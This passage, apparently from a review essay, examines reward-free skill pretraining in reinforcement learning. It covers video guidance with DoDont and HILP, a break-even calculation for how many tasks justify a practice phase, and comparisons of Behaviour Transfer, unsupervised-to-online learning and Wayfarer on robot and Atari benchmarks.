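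Kim and colleagues also compared the videos with hand-written reward functions. For the hazardous area, a simple reward of one on the safe side and zero on the other did better than the videos. But when Half Cheetah had to run without flipping, subtracting a flipping reward from a running reward worked less well, because ordinary running sometimes triggered the flipping reward. Videos seem most useful when a behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to define in a reward function.

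### What the videos were worth on later tasks

A controller that used DoDont's frozen skills to reach random goals earned more than one that used METRA's, but Kim and colleagues again show only curves. They give numbers for another experiment, in which they added the videos to HILP, the zero-shot method that learns from stored experience. The table averages their returns over four tasks per robot and two sources of experience:

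| Robot | HILP | HILP with videos | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 661 | 699 | 6% |
| Cheetah | 591 | 628 | 6% |
| Quadruped | 592 | 692 | 17% |
| Arm | 36 | 47 | 32% |

The average return over all tasks rises by 10%, from 470 to 516. The arm's large percentage gain means little in practice because it starts from a very low return. The 10% average gain is modest, given that the wanted videos showed the robot performing the same tasks used in the test. The paper gives inconsistent counts of these videos, with four per robot in the text and twelve per task in a table.

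Someone has to produce the eight videos, even though that is a small number. For the walking robots, Kim and colleagues first trained expert agents on the true task reward for more than two million steps and then filmed them. That is as long as URLB's reference agent trains, so in these experiments the task was already solved before practice began. They acknowledge that videos from the robot's own environment are not readily available, and suggest learning from ordinary videos instead. In a simulated kitchen, DoDont completed more of six tasks than METRA, but it used an entire existing dataset as its examples of wanted behavior.

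### Does guidance defeat the purpose?

One objection to using advance knowledge is that it gives up what made skill discovery attractive. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that skills learned without knowing the task can serve many different tasks, and that in an unfamiliar environment it is hard to say what an agent should learn. Guidance may also not match the later task. In one of Rho and colleagues' experiments, a prompt restricted Ant to the northern half of a plane, and its skills stayed there. If the later goal could be anywhere on the plane, half of the possible goals would lie outside the area where it had practised.

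The opposing argument is that an unguided agent will rarely find what people want, because there are too many ways for skills to differ. Rho and colleagues hold that only a small share of possible skills means anything to people. Eysenbach and colleagues raise the same worry, though they reply that DIAYN did learn useful skills for Ant, whose state is described by 111 numbers. Hussonnois and colleagues' labels give some idea of the scale of the problem. When they picked clips at random during practice, only 15% of the quadruped's clips and 2% of those from Hopper, the one-legged robot, belonged to any of the wanted categories, even though the agent was already receiving some guidance by then.

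Both arguments are sound, and the experiments do not decide between them, because the guidance usually described the tasks that were later tested. A fairer test would use one set of tasks to guide practice and another to measure learning. The experiment with DoDont's controller comes closest, since videos of running helped the robot reach goals that the videos did not specify. But reaching a goal depends on moving well, so the two tasks are closely related.

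The objection also applies less to some kinds of guidance than to others. Telling an agent to practise running helps only if the later task involves running, but telling it not to damage itself helps with almost any task. Laskin and colleagues propose guidance of the second kind. Kim and colleagues found that the quadruped took much longer to learn to run when they discouraged unwanted behaviour less but encouraged wanted behaviour as before. They did not try the reverse, which would have shown how well an agent can practise when it is told only what to avoid.

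## When does the reward-free phase repay its cost?

A short calculation shows how many tasks must share the practice before it saves steps overall. Suppose practice takes $N$ steps, and a practised agent then needs $f$ steps per task to reach a certain return. An agent that starts from random weights needs $s$ steps to reach the same return. For $K$ tasks, the practised agent uses $N + Kf$ steps in total and the other agent uses $Ks$, so practice saves steps only if $s > f$ and

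$$K > \frac{N}{s-f}.$$

With URLB's two million steps of practice and 100,000 of fine-tuning, the result depends heavily on $s$:

| Steps needed from scratch | Steps saved per task | Tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 400,000 | 5 |
| 150,000 | 50,000 | 40 |
| 100,000 or fewer | None | Never |

At exactly five tasks in the first row the totals are equal, and the saving begins with the sixth.

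Few papers report $s$. Measuring it requires training an agent from scratch until it matches the practised one, whereas URLB compares returns after a fixed number of steps. Those returns are sometimes enough to judge whether the practice was worthwhile. On URLB's robot arm, DIAYN's agent scored 15% after fine-tuning, while an agent trained from scratch scored 49%. The agent trained from scratch presumably passed 15% well before its 100,000 steps were up, so no number of such tasks would make up for the steps spent on practice.

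The savings also vary across real tasks. If the practice phase saves 400,000 steps on each of four tasks but adds 100,000 on a fifth, the average saving is 300,000, and the agent needs seven tasks instead of five to break even. Any steps spent trying out skills on a task belong in $f$. If someone repeats the whole practice phase with ten different settings to find a good one, $N$ becomes 20 million and the break-even point rises from five tasks to fifty. The tasks can share the practice only if the robot's body and surroundings stay much the same.

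### When is practice free?

The calculation so far covers practice that several tasks share. Eysenbach and colleagues also allow for practice that costs nothing because only the reward is expensive to compute. To include that case, suppose a step without reward costs a fraction $c$ of a step with reward. The condition becomes

$$K > \frac{cN}{s-f}.$$

If practice is free, $c$ is zero and any saving is a net gain from the first task. With $s = 150{,}000$, the break-even point falls from forty tasks to four if an unrewarded step counts as a tenth of a rewarded one, and to less than one task if it counts as a hundredth. If $s$ is no greater than $f$, even free practice saves nothing.

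The assumption is realistic when a simulator runs unattended and a person has to judge the results. If judging each 1,000-step attempt takes ten seconds, training from scratch for 500,000 steps takes about 83 minutes of that person's time, and fine-tuning for 100,000 steps takes about 17. Most people would probably leave a computer running overnight to save that hour.

In the usual benchmarks, such as Half Cheetah and URLB, the simulator calculates the reward from a formula at every step, so a rewarded step takes about as much computation as an unrewarded one. Experiments on these benchmarks imitate a shortage of rewards by counting only the rewarded steps. On a real robot such as D'Kitty, even practice without rewards takes time.

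If human judgements are the main expense, the untrained agent should also be allowed to use fewer of them. A person could judge a sample of its attempts, and a network trained on those judgements could predict the rest. $s$ and $f$ should then be measured in judgements instead of steps, which could make the gap between them much smaller.

Practice can be worthwhile even when it increases the total number of steps, because the agent can do it before anyone needs the result. A person waiting for a robot to learn a task cares about $f$ and $s$, not $N$, and so does someone who downloads a model that others have trained. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), for example, assumes access to a pre-trained model and looks for a quick way to find the right code for a new reward by acting in the environment, without retraining the model. Someone using an existing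 model can reasonably ignore the steps spent on practice, but someone deciding whether to train one has to count them.

### Getting more out of the same practice

The break-even point also falls if the agent reuses more of what it learned. In URLB, the agent loses its stored experience before fine-tuning begins. *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an alternative called Explore2Offline. This method keeps the transitions from the reward-free phase, labels them with the new task's reward and learns from them, so the agent can use information from the whole phase instead of only the final policy.

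If this method worked so well that the agent needed no new steps, the break-even point would fall from forty tasks to fourteen with $s = 150{,}000$. With $s = 500{,}000$, it would fall only from five to four, because the reward-free phase already accounts for most of the steps. The method also needs a reward that can be applied to stored transitions, so it works better when a formula computes the reward than when a person has to judge two million steps.

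Campos, Sprechmann and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, reuse the practised behaviour itself. They argue that fine-tuning wastes it, since an agent that starts from an exploring policy soon overwrites that policy as it learns the task. Their method, Behaviour Transfer, keeps the practised policy frozen and trains a new network for the task. The new agent uses the old policy in two ways:

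- At random moments, the old policy takes over for a while. Most of these flights are short, but the agent draws their length from a distribution with a long tail. With the paper's setting, about 61% last a single step and roughly one in 160 lasts a hundred steps or more.
- The agent has one extra action, which means "do what the old policy would do here". It learns the value of this action as it does for any other, so it can ignore the old policy when that policy is unhelpful.

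The old policy came from Never Give Up (NGU), which rewards an agent for reaching states that are new both within the episode and overall. NGU does not use mutual information to learn skills, so the results concern reward-free practice in general.

On twelve Atari games, Behaviour Transfer reached a median score of 368, where 0 is random play and 100 is the human level. The same learning algorithm without the old policy reached 196. Removing either the flights or the extra action lowered the score to 224. The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage a little, since Campos and colleagues chose some of the games because another technique that explores in long stretches had improved scores on them.

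The benefit of a longer reward-free phase depended on how hard the reward was to find. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, a longer phase improved results after transfer even when the pretrained policy's own score had stopped rising. It made no difference in *Pong*, where points come often.

An Atari game normally has only one score, so reusing a pretrained policy across tasks in the same game requires extra rewards. Campos and colleagues created two new rewards for *Ms Pacman* and two for *Hero*. In one, Pac-Man earns points only for eating ghosts, and in a harder version he also loses ten points for every dot he eats. A single pretrained policy per game helped with all three tasks, even though on the new ones that policy alone often earned very little or a negative score. Copying its weights sped up early learning but often lowered final scores.

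Campos and colleagues count interaction only during training with a reward, and expect many tasks to share the reward-free phase if it does become expensive. The result is much less favourable when every frame is counted, because the reward-free phase took 16 billion frames and each of the three tasks then had up to 5 billion. Training from scratch on all three tasks for 5 billion frames each would take 15 billion, fewer than the reward-free phase alone. Even if the pretrained agent needed no further frames, the reward-free phase would save frames across three tasks only if an agent trained from scratch needed an average of more than about 5.3 billion per task to do as well.

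In the hardest games, an untrained agent may never find the reward. Then $s$ has no upper limit, and a single task can justify any amount of reward-free practice. But this holds only if the best available agent without practice also never finds the reward. The two main comparison agents explored by taking random actions or by repeating one action for a while. Neither received NGU's bonus for reaching new states while learning the game. A comparison agent with that bonus would have shown whether the exploration had to happen before learning the game.

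### Is it better to pre-train for the task?

When the task is already known, pre-training for it seems the obvious choice. Kim, Park and Levine (2024), in *Unsupervised-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, compared this with pre-training on skills, using the same recorded data for both. The skill-based route has four stages:

1. The agent learns skills from the recordings with HILP, the distance-based method described earlier, without using any task reward.
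2. It finds the code that suits the task, either from the goal or by fitting the rewards of a small sample of transitions.
3. It rescales the task reward to have the same mean and spread as the intrinsic reward.
4. It fixes the code and continues training the actor and critic in the environment.

Rescaling corrects for a critic that predicts returns of the wrong size. Without it, performance dropped at the start of fine-tuning on tasks with frequent rewards, and the agents ended up considerably worse.

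The table shows scores before and after training in the environment. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance. In the mazes, a four-legged robot has to reach a target, and in the kitchen, a robot arm has to complete four tasks. IQL is an algorithm for learning from recordings, and Kim and colleagues also used it to train the skills in these environments. Cal-QL is designed for moving from recordings to live training. The agent without pre-training could still learn from the recordings.

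| Task and type of data | No pre-training, IQL | Task reward, IQL | Task reward, Cal-QL | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest maze, diverse | 4 | 13 → 29 | 5 → 5 | 22 → 54 |
| Largest maze, play | 5 | 17 → 29 | 15 → 13 | 17 → 58 |
| Large maze, diverse | 71 | 40 → 59 | 33 → 95 | 11 → 95 |
| Large maze, play | 56 | 41 → 51 | 26 → 90 | 14 → 88 |
| Kitchen, partial | 74 | 40 → 60 | 67 → 79 | 48 → 75 |
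| Kitchen, mixed | 61 | 48 → 48 | 38 → 80 | 48 → 74 |

Skills scored higher than IQL's task-specific pre-training on all six tasks, but that was a weak baseline, because IQL did better without pre-training on four of them. Skills scored far higher than Cal-QL in the largest maze, about the same in the large one, and slightly lower in the kitchen. RLPD, which uses no pre-training, scored 94 and 81 in the large maze but zero in the largest. The benefit is again clearest where the goal is hardest to reach. Most of the comparison scores come from earlier papers, so small differences are unreliable.

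In the large maze, the skill-based agent, pretrained without the task reward, began with a much lower score than IQL's task-specific agent but finished well above it. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that a critic trained on one sparse reward tends to represent successive states almost identically, while one trained on many intrinsic rewards has to tell them apart. Their measurements of the critics' internal features are consistent with this. Transferring the critic also helped more than transferring the policy, which is unexpected given that Rajeswar and colleagues chose to discard the critic. Rescaling the rewards may account for part of the difference.

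Pre-training here uses computation but no environment steps, and the task-specific route must repeat it for every task. Kim and colleagues pre-trained one skill-based model per robot and fine-tuned it separately for each of four tasks. It matched or beat models pre-trained separately for those tasks. If each round of pre-training takes the same computation on either route, the skill-based route needs less of it with as few as two tasks. It doesn't necessarily need fewer rewards, though. Choosing the code took rewards for as little as 0.2% of the recorded transitions, but the published fine-tuning procedure also uses the recordings with their task rewards.

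All the agents received the recordings without having to collect them. For some of the robots, an exploring agent had collected them earlier, so there was a reward-free phase that none of the totals include. Kim and colleagues also found that skills help less when the recordings are narrow and already close to the task. Someone who has to collect the data could choose to collect exactly that kind, which would favour the task-specific route.

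In *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026), an agent with pre-learned skills learned to make a wooden pickaxe in a simplified *Minecraft*-like game within about 30,000 steps, while an agent without skills never learned it. The skills came from up to 500 demonstrations by a planner that could already make a stone pickaxe, which requires making a wooden one first. The 30,000 steps include neither the demonstrations nor the work of building the planner.

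### Learning the skills during the task

An agent can avoid a separate reward-free phase by learning skills while it pursues the task. Lintunen and Machado's Wayfarer does this with ten skills. Each skill has a 20% chance of ending at every step, so it lasts five steps on average. The skills' intrinsic rewards do not depend on the game's score, but the agent learns from the score when to use each skill, and those choices determine what experience the skills are trained on.

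Lintunen and Machado trained Wayfarer with and without skills for 100 million frames on ten difficult Atari games. Skills raised the median score by a factor of 2.51 but the mean by a factor of only 1.21, so the gain varied widely between games. Both versions used the same total number of frames, and neither had any earlier training, but the version with skills needs extra computation to train the networks that produce them.

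The full experiment ran for 200 million frames. Rainbow and IQN (a different algorithm from IQL) are established agents without skills, and DreamerV3 learns a world model. The table gives the median score over several runs:

| Game | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 0 | 2,524 | 5,108 |
| *Private Eye* | 100 | 172 | 39,990 | 40,468 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 692 | 0 | 1,625 |
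| *Pong* | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.5 | 20.1 |
| *Beam Rider* | 17,143 | 18,866 | 33,864 | 5,168 |

Wayfarer did best where rewards are hard to find, made no difference in *Pong* and did much worse in *Beam Rider*. Lintunen and Machado note that differences in the agents' settings may favour Rainbow and IQN. In *Private Eye*, one skill could reach an important object after 6% of the training. Reaching it with single actions takes about 600 correct decisions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Wayfarer mostly chose skills in rooms it had recently discovered and switched to single actions as the rooms became familiar. Behaviour Transfer's agents likewise used their extra action most early in training.

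These results give separate practice a stronger baseline to beat. Suppose an agent needs 500,000 steps to learn a task from scratch, but only 300,000 if it discovers skills along the way. Separate practice then saves 200,000 steps per task instead of 400,000, and the break-even point rises from five tasks to ten. Separate practice still has one advantage, because the agent learns its skills once instead of again for every task. Lintunen and Machado contrast Wayfarer with METRA and CSF, which practise first, but did not compare them experimentally.

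### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

None of these experiments lets the untrained agent train on the task for as many extra steps as the other agents spend on reward-free practice. URLB's published scores allow a rough comparison for a single task, and training on the task directly is clearly better. CIC uses 2.1 million steps, including practice, and averages 76% of what the reference agent earns after two million steps on the task.

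With four tasks for one robot, practice and fine-tuning total 600,000 steps per task. The fair baseline is therefore an agent trained from scratch for 600,000 steps on each task, with the same learning algorithm and network size. URLB's main scores cover agents without practice after 100,000 and two million steps, but this comparison needs their score after 600,000.

The baseline should also be allowed to use an exploration bonus or discover skills during training. Both methods should get the same amount of computation, and the same number of judgements if a person supplies the reward. Hyperparameter tuning should count towards these totals or use different tasks from the final test. Researchers could then repeat the comparison with one task, two, four and so on, to find how many are needed before the reward-free phase gives an advantage.
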